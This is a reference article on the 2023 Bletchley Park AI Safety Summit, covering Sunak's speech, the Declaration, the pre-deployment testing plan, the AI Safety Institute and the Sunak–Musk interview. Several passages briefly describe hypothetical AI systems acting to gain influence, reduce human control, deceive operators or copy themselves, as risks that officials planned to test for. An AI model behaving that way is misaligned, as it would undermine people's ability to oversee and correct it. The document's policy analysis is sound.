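# The 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and James Titcomb's coverage of it

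## Titcomb's coverage and Sunak's case for a summit, June to October 2023

James Titcomb is a technology journalist who covered the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 for *The Telegraph*, a British daily newspaper. At the two-day summit, governments, AI companies and researchers discussed the dangers of the most advanced AI. The British government hosted it at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked on the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

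There is little independent information about Titcomb, though the events he covered are much better documented. Roush (2021), in *Titcomb, Silicon Valley bureau chief for Telegram, becoming tech editor*, wrote that he was returning to London that June as the Telegraph's technology editor, a post he had held before. He had run the paper's Silicon Valley bureau since August 2018, managing five reporters. Earlier he had been its technology news editor and, for two years, a business reporter there, after working at *City AM*, a London business newspaper. His Telegraph articles on the summit were not available for this reference, so it cannot report his assessment of the event from his own text. No independent account of any summit report under his name was found either, and his newspaper's opinions may not be his own.

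### From Washington to Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023 while visiting President Joe Biden in Washington. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the summit was meant to get countries, technology companies and researchers to agree on how to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI. In May, Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the three leading developers, in Downing Street. A week before the announcement, hundreds of AI experts and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Every outside endorsement in the government's press release came from a company executive, which fits critics' later allegations about the summit.

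In June, Sunak hoped for more than a conference. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) mentioned a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Five days later, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), he was due to repeat the pitch to the industry at London Tech Week. Verdict (2023) reported that Sunak faced questions in Washington about why the United States would listen to a "mid-sized" nation, and that he replied that Britain was a global leader in AI.

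The government had already announced one part of the plan in April, a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of public money, as Computer Weekly reported. (A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that it can be adapted to many tasks.) Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce and answered directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers wanted it to have the speed and freedom of the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

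Hogarth's first job was to hire. When he arrived in June, the science and technology department had some 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its team had more than 50 years of combined experience. By 30 October, Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years and reported 11 partner organisations. Combined years of experience are a loose measure of a team's ability, but the starting point was so low that the growth was clearly real. The seven founding advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. None of the seven worked for a company then building the most advanced models, although one, Paul Christiano, had earlier led a team at OpenAI.

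On 7 September the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name that marked a change of emphasis. In April the government had presented the £100 million as a way to help Britain adopt safe AI. In September, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers told MPs that the new name acknowledged the team's role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. The government used "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the models it covers change as the best ones improve. In 2023 they were mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

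The UK government chose Bletchley Park in August. In its announcement, *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, ministers emphasised the site's history, particularly two wartime codebreakers, Jack Good and Donald Michie, who went on to write extensively about AI. Sunak put two representatives in charge of the negotiations, Jonathan Black and the technology investor Matt Clifford. Clifford also became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board. By mid-October their draft of a joint statement was circulating among the guests. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, described a text dated 16 October that warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out deliberate misuse and systems that might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". Britain also wanted follow-up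 meetings every six months and a yearly expert report on the science.

### The speech of 26 October

Sunak made his fullest public case a week before the summit, at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began with the benefits and called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He then said that the responsible thing to do was to talk about the fears. He said the government was taking the unusual step of publishing its own analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

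Sunak began with the ways people might misuse AI. He said it could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, help terrorists spread fear and destruction on a greater scale, and help criminals carry out cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. He then raised the possibility that humanity might lose control of AI completely, which he confined to "the most unlikely but extreme cases". PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* gave a rather different list that included rising unemployment and poverty, neither of which appears in the official text.

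This last danger, that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is known as existential risk. Sunak quoted the experts' one-sentence statement on extinction but hedged it heavily. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk "right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He gave two reasons for acting anyway. The first was that the consequences would be so serious that a government ought to prepare, however unlikely the event. The second was that many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning, so leaders had a duty to take it seriously. This second reason depends on trusting the developers' motives, and many of the summit's critics had little trust in them.

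*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published with the speech, describes two ways such a loss of control might happen. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or works better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or AI systems might themselves act to gain influence. To do so, a system would need both a disposition to reduce human control, whether from a malicious instruction or from goals its makers never intended, and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. According to the paper, the systems of 2023 lacked that ability. *Frontier AI* reported that many experts thought a loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic" and that many others thought it very unlikely, and it called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". The paper was explicitly not government policy, but its caution was much like Sunak's.

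Sunak argued that governments should not leave AI safety to the companies. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that competition pushed them to build the best models fastest. They should not be "marking their own homework", he said. He added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, and only states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe.

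Sunak said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He said this was partly a matter of principle, because his government would always presume in favour of innovation, and partly practical, because nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. He wanted the state to learn to test the models for itself first, and announced an AI Safety Institute to do this. He also proposed a global expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, but no longer mentioned the idea of a global regulator from June. He defended his decision to invite China to the summit.

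If companies should not mark their own homework, someone else must be able to examine their models, and in October 2023 that depended on the companies' consent. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had promised the taskforce deep access to their models, and Sunak presented their trust as a British advantage, but he named no power to compel a company that changed its mind. The day after the speech, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described how officials had "encouraged" developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, which was also a request. Sunak's claim that the £100 million was more than any other country had spent on AI safety also needs a qualification, because the taskforce's remit still included building up British AI capability and finding uses for AI in public services.

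Gill (2023) gave the approach a qualified welcome in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government think tank on the day of the speech. He thought it was right to establish the facts before choosing solutions, and to pay attention to unlikely but high-impact dangers, as Covid had shown. But he doubted that Britain could lead an international position before it had finished working out its own.

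### The dispute over the agenda

The most organised opposition came from people who thought Sunak was focusing on the wrong risks and listening to the wrong people. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to him. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) introduced the letter on behalf of the campaign group Connected by Data, which coordinated it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights. The signatories called the summit a closed event, too taken up with "remote" existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They listed harms that people were already suffering, including dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and discredited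 predictive policing. They argued that dealing with these harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

Some of them had advised the government. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* highlighted Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had been interim chair of the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

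The UK government gave its general answer in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event that officials last updated the day after the letter. It said the summit would concentrate on misuse and loss of control because these risks were new and called for an urgent international conversation. Officials said they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or mass automation, but the summit should not duplicate existing work on those problems in domestic policy and in forums such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. They limited the summit to around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. Others could contribute through a ministerial roundtable with civil society groups, online question sessions and four official events before the summit.

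This division of labour is reasonable, since a meeting about everything would probably have agreed on very little. The case for it is weaker domestically. The government referred people worried about present harms, such as bias and automation, to its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. But ministers had told Parliament in September that they would hold back their response to the white paper's consultation until they could take account of the summit, which had a different focus. The answer on participation also doesn't resolve the unions' complaint, because none of the partners for the four official events represents workers. The partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, an industry association.

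Part of the quarrel was over the word "frontier", which both the government and AI companies used. In July four companies launched an industry body and defined frontier models as ones that *exceed* the most advanced existing models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quoted Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, describing "frontier" as "an undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. His objection applies fully to the companies' definition but less to the government's, whose phrase "match or exceed" includes the best models already on the market. Even so, software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers is usually built for one task, and the summit covered such narrow systems only where they might have dangerous capabilities.

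The agenda shifted a little under this pressure. Strait's colleague Michael Birtwhistle told PoliticsHome that a plan "very much about existential risk and biosecurity" had widened over the summer to include misinformation that might damage democratic institutions. Official documents partly support this. The government's paper of 27 October listed "societal harms" alongside misuse and loss of control, and Sunak promised that the new institute would examine bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks. Birtwhistle still thought the summit was largely about models that did not yet exist.

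The evidence on the companies' influence is mixed. Sunak wanted the state to check their work, and he was building a team that could do it. But he was also relying on their cooperation, quoting their warnings as a reason to act and leaving binding rules for later. The heads of the leading developers expected to attend, and he had booked Elon Musk for a public conversation afterwards, while smaller firms and charities got few places or none. IPPR's *UK’s global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023) had criticised the government the day before Sunak used the homework metaphor, warning that too much self-regulation would let powerful corporations mark their own homework.

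Gill wrote that the gamble would have paid off if, in three years' time (October 2026), Britain was at the forefront of an international network modelled on the climate panel, setting the global agenda on AI.

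## The two days at Bletchley Park: who came and what they agreed

### Who came

The summit opened on Wednesday 1 November 2023 with a video message from King Charles. About 150 people took part over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). That was about 50% more than officials had planned for. The day before the summit, the UK government published a guest list of 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and seven multilateral bodies, including the United Nations and the European Commission.

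The companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's new firm xAI, along with Alibaba and Tencent from China. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that half of the 40 industry attendees had their headquarters in the United States. Some groups that study the present harms of AI had places, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade union did.

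Governments sent representatives of very different ranks. Of the other G7 countries, only Italy sent its head of government, Giorgia Meloni. President Biden sent his vice president, Kamala Harris, and Ursula von der Leyen came for the European Commission. Australia sent its deputy prime minister, Canada its innovation minister and China a vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. Emmanuel Macron of France, Olaf Scholz of Germany and Justin Trudeau of Canada did not attend, although UKTN (2023) had said in October that Macron was likely to come.

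Reports differ on whether 28 or 29 countries agreed the summit's main statement, the Bletchley Declaration. The official list names 28 states and the European Union. The confusion goes back to the UK government's press release of 1 November, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), which counts the EU among the 28 in its summary but adds it to them in the main text. Hogarth later repeated the summary's count. The guest list also differs slightly from the Declaration's list. New Zealand was on the guest list but joined the Declaration only in October 2024, while Chile agreed the Declaration without having been on the guest list.

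### The quarrel over China

Sunak's invitation to China divided his own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him the week before the summit asking him to reconsider. According to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that no reasonable person expected it to abide by anything agreed there. Forrest and Devlin reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (2023) that she also accused the government of inconsistency. Ministers had decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network, and she thought the same concerns should have guided the guest list.

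Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance smelled of appeasement. But Bob Seely, another of the party's China hawks, called the invitation "broadly good news", though he thought China might watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

Sunak answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He also limited Chinese officials to the first day and reserved the second for "like-minded" countries.

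On the first day Wu shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China two weeks earlier. Wu said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which one American analyst took as a reference to those restrictions (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). He also defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and run them. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a session that was more cautious about open release, and its published summary warned that nobody can withdraw an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous.

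China's part in the second day is less clear than most accounts suggest. On 2 November the news site Rappler carried a report that China was not present that day. A day later the Chinese science ministry said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that Thursday, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Britain had not listed him among the participants, he was missing from the group photograph, and a British spokesperson would not comment.

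Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, ran separate meetings that day, so Wu may have sat with the ministers rather than the leaders. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China as invited only to the ministerial meeting, but *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places Wu in the leaders' closed meetings. China did not join that day's agreement on testing, and its ministry declined to explain why.

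In his closing speech, Sunak said that some people had said he shouldn't invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". That did not answer Truss's point about whether China would keep an agreement. The Declaration was a poor test of this because it contains very little that a government could break.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The governments published the Declaration on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) begins with the benefits of AI and its everyday risks. The signatories affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They note that people already use AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there too. They call fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and human oversight "critically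 important". So the campaigners who had complained about the agenda got their subjects into the text, but the signatories committed to no new action on them and mostly welcomed the work of other forums.

The next paragraph deals with frontier AI. Its definition follows the British government's and adds narrow systems with similarly harmful capabilities. The signatories name two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system does what people want it to do. They say they are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse, because nobody fully understands what these models can do, so their abilities are hard to predict. The best-known line comes next and is about the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

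The British draft of 16 October was blunter about loss of control and included a warning about systems that try to gain influence of their own. The final version omits that warning and does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction".

The signatories say that companies building frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". They encourage "context-appropriate transparency" about how companies plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. A company could satisfy this without publishing test results, allowing outside testing or withholding any model.

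The signatories agreed to identify the risks they share and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each will also develop policies based on those risks, though they accept that countries' approaches will differ. These policies include more openness from companies, better testing tools and more expertise inside government. The signatories also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, to keep talking, and to meet again in 2024.

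The Bletchley Declaration is not binding. It sets no thresholds or budget, requires no inspections, and gives no date except the year of the next meeting. It uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in its central promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. This loose wording probably helps explain how the United States and China could both agree to it. Still, both had now said publicly, in the same words, that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, which gave later negotiations an agreed starting point.

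The discussions at Bletchley went further than the Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects summaries of the first day's eight discussions, which Britain published as chair and not as its own policy. The group on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but found too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. Its summary raises the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier development. Donelan chaired the group on company safety policies, which concluded that these policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace the need for governments to regulate. Her government had said a week earlier that it would not rush to regulate. Another group, on AI's effects on society, described the risks from existing systems as an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

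### Harris's speech in London

Kamala Harris used the word "existential" in the same way that afternoon, at the US embassy in London. Her speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), began with AI-enabled cyber-attacks and bioweapons, which she said demanded global action. But she said other threats were already doing harm and felt existential to the people they hit. Her examples were an older patient who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She argued that governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" to define AI safety.

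Kamala Harris went further than Sunak on regulation. She called the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from 15 AI companies an initial step. Without regulation and strong oversight, she said, some technology companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies. She wanted Congress to pass laws quickly.

The American measures that week ranged from model testing to military use of AI. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) set out a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards. The institute would test models for dangerous capabilities and write guidance on labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination by algorithms. Draft rules would make federal agencies assess the impact of the AI they use and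 let people appeal against harm from it. Ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest, including protections for workers. Thirty-one countries by the White House's count, and 30 by Harris's, had joined a declaration on the responsible use of AI by armed forces.

The strongest measure was an executive order that Biden had signed on 30 October, two days before the summit. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the commerce secretary to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government about their training runs, their protections against model theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until officials set a better threshold, this applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly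 biological sequences. Compliance was mandatory because the order rested on the Defense Production Act, but companies reported their own tests, and the section gave officials no power to stop a release. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

All this was less of an American rebuke to Sunak than it may seem, because the two governments were not that far apart on the risks. Harris took the catastrophic dangers seriously, and Britain's new institute was also going to study bias and misinformation. Sunak's spokesman had already been asked whether the Biden administration might distract from the summit, but on the day of Harris's speech Sunak told her it was "incredibly significant". The governments differed more over compulsion, because the United States had just placed a legal duty on developers while Britain was still relying on their goodwill.

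### The testing plan and the new institute

On 2 November Sunak met a smaller group of leaders, company heads and civil society representatives. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports that only three came from civil society, including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. The main result was a plan to test frontier models before and after release. Testing before release, called pre-deployment testing, means examining a model for dangerous abilities.

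Ten countries and the EU joined the plan: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China's absence drew the attention, but 18 of the 28 states behind the Declaration were missing, including India and Brazil, and no country from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East took part. (Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain had the EU to speak for them.)

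Sunak called it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. The joint text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is much more tentative. Its participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. Governments recognise "their increasing role" in making sure outside evaluations happen. They "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in testing, and "will plan to" collaborate and to share results where it is safe. Shared standards will follow "in due course". No company specifically promises in the text to hand over a model.

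In Britain's summary of the summit, the chair reports that the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models, and welcomes their commitments to let the new British institute test models before release. Sunak also said they had agreed to deepen the access Britain already had. The testing commitment was real, but the public had mainly the host's word for it, and no detail on how much access testers would get, how long before release they would get it, or what would happen if they found something alarming.

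Britain's part in the plan was the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had promised the week before and now launched. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that the Frontier AI Taskforce would become the institute, with Hogarth remaining as chair. The institute would have priority access to a £300 million network of research computers, and it already had partnerships with the new American institute and the government of Singapore. Its first task was to prepare a process for testing the models that companies would release in 2024. The government could carry out this work by itself, unlike the joint plan, and had already begun.

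The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it would test advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Officials planned four kinds of test:

- whether a model helps people do harm, for instance with cyber-attacks or biological weapons;
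- how it affects society, including through bias and manipulation;
- how well its safeguards and security hold up against attack;
- whether it has abilities that might lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The institute could evaluate companies' AI systems, or mark their homework, in Sunak's phrase, only if the companies chose to submit them. It was not a regulator, and it would not declare any system safe or have responsibility for decisions about release.

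### The scientific report and the next summits

The summit produced a smaller version of Sunak's global expert panel, a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. All the countries at Bletchley, including China, agreed to support it. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio's team to summarising existing research, without doing its own or making policy recommendations. Participating countries would nominate experts to an advisory panel, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The narrow remit probably made the report easier to accept. The report was among the firmest results of the two days, since Britain had already commissioned it and promised publication before the next summit.

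South Korea agreed to co-host a short virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full summit in person a year later. Britain had wanted meetings every six months, and the first year's meetings roughly kept to that schedule.

The participants left the harder questions for these later meetings. Several had suggested that the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some wanted governments to presume certain models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, or to begin testing while a model was still in training. The chair's summary lists these among the "more ambitious policies" for future sessions and records no decision on any of them.

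## The Sunak–Musk conversation and the first verdicts on the summit

### The conversation at Lancaster House

On the evening of 2 November, a few hours after closing the summit, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk on a small stage at Lancaster House, a London mansion that the government often uses for diplomatic occasions. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, owned the social network X (formerly Twitter) and had launched his AI company, xAI, in July. Villegas (2023) reported in *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will reach 'a point'* that more than 300 business leaders attended and that the interview lasted 50 minutes.

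Nobody outside the room could watch the conversation live. Downing Street kept television cameras out and released its own footage, and X streamed the conversation later, according to ITV News' *Elon Musk tells Rishi Sunak AI will bring a time* (2023). The fullest eyewitness account, the New Statesman's *Sunak’s softball interview with Elon Musk was embarrassing to watch* (2023), adds that X had exclusive broadcast rights and that other channels could use its footage. Journalists sat in the back rows on one side and could not ask questions. The business guests may have been able to, because Yao (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit* that Sunak took questions from the audience.

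At the press conference earlier that day, *The Telegraph* had asked why Sunak was not streaming the event live. The report of that question names no journalist, so it is unclear whether Titcomb asked it. The question was reasonable, since a prime minister was speaking in a government building and Musk, whom he was interviewing, owned the outlet that carried the conversation.

Musk's prediction about work got most of the headlines. He called AI "the most disruptive force in history" and said it would be smarter than the smartest human. "There will come a point where no job is needed," he told Sunak, but people could still work for personal satisfaction. He said everyone would have a "universal high income" in an "age of abundance", rather than a universal basic income, which is a regular state payment that covers essentials. He also compared AI to a magic genie that grants any wish, and joked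 that those stories rarely end well.

Sunak answered that he believed work gives people meaning, and asked where they would find drive and purpose without it. He also said that people should think of AI as a "co-pilot" and that good education was the best way to help them adapt. Forrest (2023), in *Sunak clashes with Elon Musk*, treated this as a real disagreement, while Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, wrote that Sunak had let Musk's claims about work go unchallenged. Sunak objected to the prospect of a world without work but did not question Musk's prediction that it would come. The New Statesman noted that he never asked where the energy or materials for this abundance would come from. The issue returned to British politics in early 2026, when *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that a government minister, Jason Stockwood,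 was calling for a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI.

Sunak also described the plan to test models before release and asked what governments should do about the risks. Musk said he dealt with regulators all the time because of his cars, rockets and satellites, and disagreed with less than 1% of regulations. He said people in Silicon Valley were right to fear that oversight would be annoying, but that "having a referee is a good thing" (quoted from the transcript of a Dailymotion clip). The New Statesman pointed out that less than a month earlier he had posted that regulation was slowly strangling civilisation.

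ITV News took the remark as apparent support for Britain's approach. The comparison makes that approach sound stronger than it was, because the new AI Safety Institute had no equivalent of a referee's power to stop play or send someone off. It could not block a release or insist on seeing a model.

Musk was more worried about humanoid robots. He said you can escape a Tesla by running up a flight of stairs, but a humanoid robot can chase you anywhere, and a software update might one day make it less friendly. He wanted robots to have a hardwired off switch. Sunak said that everyone had seen films that end with someone switching the machines off, and that delegates had discussed off switches at Bletchley. The government's own discussion paper mostly described loss of control as people gradually handing decisions to software or AI systems gaining influence, and an off switch on a robot would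 do little about either.

Musk gave Sunak the endorsement he wanted for inviting China to the summit. He said the objection he heard most often to AI safety rules was that China would ignore them and jump ahead. But when he visited China earlier that year, he said, safety had been the main subject of his talks about AI with the country's leaders, and they took it seriously. He called China's presence at the summit "essential" and said the exercise was "pointless" without it. According to Yao, Sunak replied that the decision had not been easy, that many people had criticised him for it, and that China had signed the same communiqué as everyone else. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it had stayed out of the testing plan Sunak announced that same day.

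They also discussed open-source models, one of the subjects the summit had not agreed on. Musk thought these models were six to 12 months behind closed ones and that this gap might be acceptable. He said he had "a slight bias" towards openness because outsiders can at least see what is going on, but he wondered whether anyone really knows what is going on inside an AI model, even an open one.

### A prime minister as interviewer

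Complaints about the event began before it took place. Sunak had announced it with a video in which the "10" on the door of Downing Street turned into the X logo. Tania Duarte, co-founder of the AI literacy charity We and AI, told PoliticsHome in *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"* that she had thought it was a joke. She objected to the government lending its front door to a platform that, in her view, had undone much of what democracy is about. A European Commission study that year found that X had the highest proportion of disinformation posts of the large social networks, which was awkward for the host of a summit that had just warned about AI making disinformation worse.

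Sunak did raise the subject on stage. He asked why Musk had moved away from human moderators to "community notes", which let users add corrections to posts. Musk said that whoever appoints the censors ends up controlling information. Sunak called the system "the wisdom of the crowds". The New Statesman complained that he had not mentioned the system's critics, who say it has helped Russia suppress reporting on the war in Ukraine.

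Some of the harshest comments on the conversation came from people sympathetic to the summit or to Sunak's party. Gill, who thought the summit a success, called the conversation "oddly deferential". He thought a prime minister might seem to devalue the office by going on an entrepreneur's own channel to ask for his predictions and seek his approval for inviting China. Ed Vaizey, a Conservative peer and former culture minister, said that Sunak was "playing the Mini-Me to Elon Musk", according to LBC's *Sunak branded ‘out of touch’ for saying people should give up pay* (2023). Labour's Jonathan Ashworth instead criticised Sunak for saying he wanted more people to give up a regular pay cheque, start companies and be comfortable with failure, which Ashworth called out of touch in a cost-of-living crisis.

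Many people speculated about Sunak's motives. Guests at a fringe event told PoliticsHome that he was preparing for a job in technology after politics. The New Statesman thought he more likely wanted Musk, as a kind of new press baron, to help him reach "anti-woke" voters before the next election.

Sunak defended the conversation by saying that Musk had both built AI and warned about it for more than ten years, and that governments would have to work with the companies developing it. A Conservative backbencher said the only thing worse than talking to Musk was not talking to him. A Labour shadow minister agreed that nobody could ignore a man with so much influence in the field, but called a question-and-answer session that promoted his platform "sycophantic and desperate". This distinction between engaging with Musk and promoting his platform seems right, because Musk had already been at Bletchley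 with the other company heads, and Sunak could have consulted him there without interviewing him on X.

Much of the coverage of the interview was about the end of work and robots climbing stairs, which weakens the other argument for the event, that Musk drew attention to AI safety. He did draw attention, and GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) called the interview the summit's "biggest celebrity draw", but officials had deliberately left mass automation to other forums. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, a newsletter from the campaign group behind October's open letter, said the interview overshadowed everything the summit had achieved. Gray, in *The banality of Elon’s chat with Rishi*, was less bothered. He found it hard to either enjoy or hate the interview, and thought everyone had already had much the same conversation many times that year.

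Musk expressed mixed views of the summit. Hours before the interview, he posted a cartoon of British, American, European and Chinese leaders warning about AI while secretly hoping to develop it first, and captioned it "Sigh". Henshall (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* that Musk thanked Sunak on stage and said the summit would "go down in history as being very important".

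### The first verdicts

No independent account reports Titcomb's verdict on the summit. Connected by Data's long list of reactions and coverage includes two *Telegraph* items, one about a government chatbot for taxes and pensions and one an interview with Labour's Peter Kyle. The list gives no author for either item and doesn't present either as an assessment of the summit.

The critics who did publish verdicts often judged the summit by different standards. It fared best when judged as diplomacy. Gill wrote that two weeks earlier its package of announcements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes". He declared in his headline that the gamble had paid off, although in October he had given it three years to do so. He was more guarded in the text. He thought that other countries had "humoured" Britain's wish to lead as much as they had embraced it, and that Britain's influence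 might already have peaked, because South Korea and France would host the next meetings and most of the leading companies were American.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and judged the summit more favourably. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called the interview with Musk "silly" and the agreements thin on detail, but concluded that the summit had "moved the world forward on AI safety". He argued mainly that the internet's designers never held such a conversation about security, and that this has led to cyber-attacks and other harms ever since. He wrote that Bletchley was more of a conference than a summit, and that the alternative was no meeting at all rather than a better one.

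That is a low bar, and even without the summit, the G7 and the Biden administration were already acting on AI. Martin's better point was that officials and companies now had deadlines for having something to show, and he thought bureaucracies respond to deadlines.

Zvi Mowshowitz, an American blogger who follows AI closely, also called the summit a success, mainly because it had secured two more summits. He was pleased that the largest developers had published safety policies, which outsiders could now compare and criticise. But he was disappointed that the Declaration left out existential risk and that Sunak avoided the subject in his closing speech. He said he would not be surprised if people looked back on the summit in five years as either a watershed or a day when nothing important happened.

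Martin had the opposite worry, that talk of extinction might divert effort from practical problems. He recalled that governments had spent years preparing for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. Two of the summit's admirers thus disagreed about what it should have focused on, and each could find support in the Declaration, which mentioned catastrophe but not extinction. Martin called the lack of agreement about the dangers the biggest problem the summit had left unsolved.

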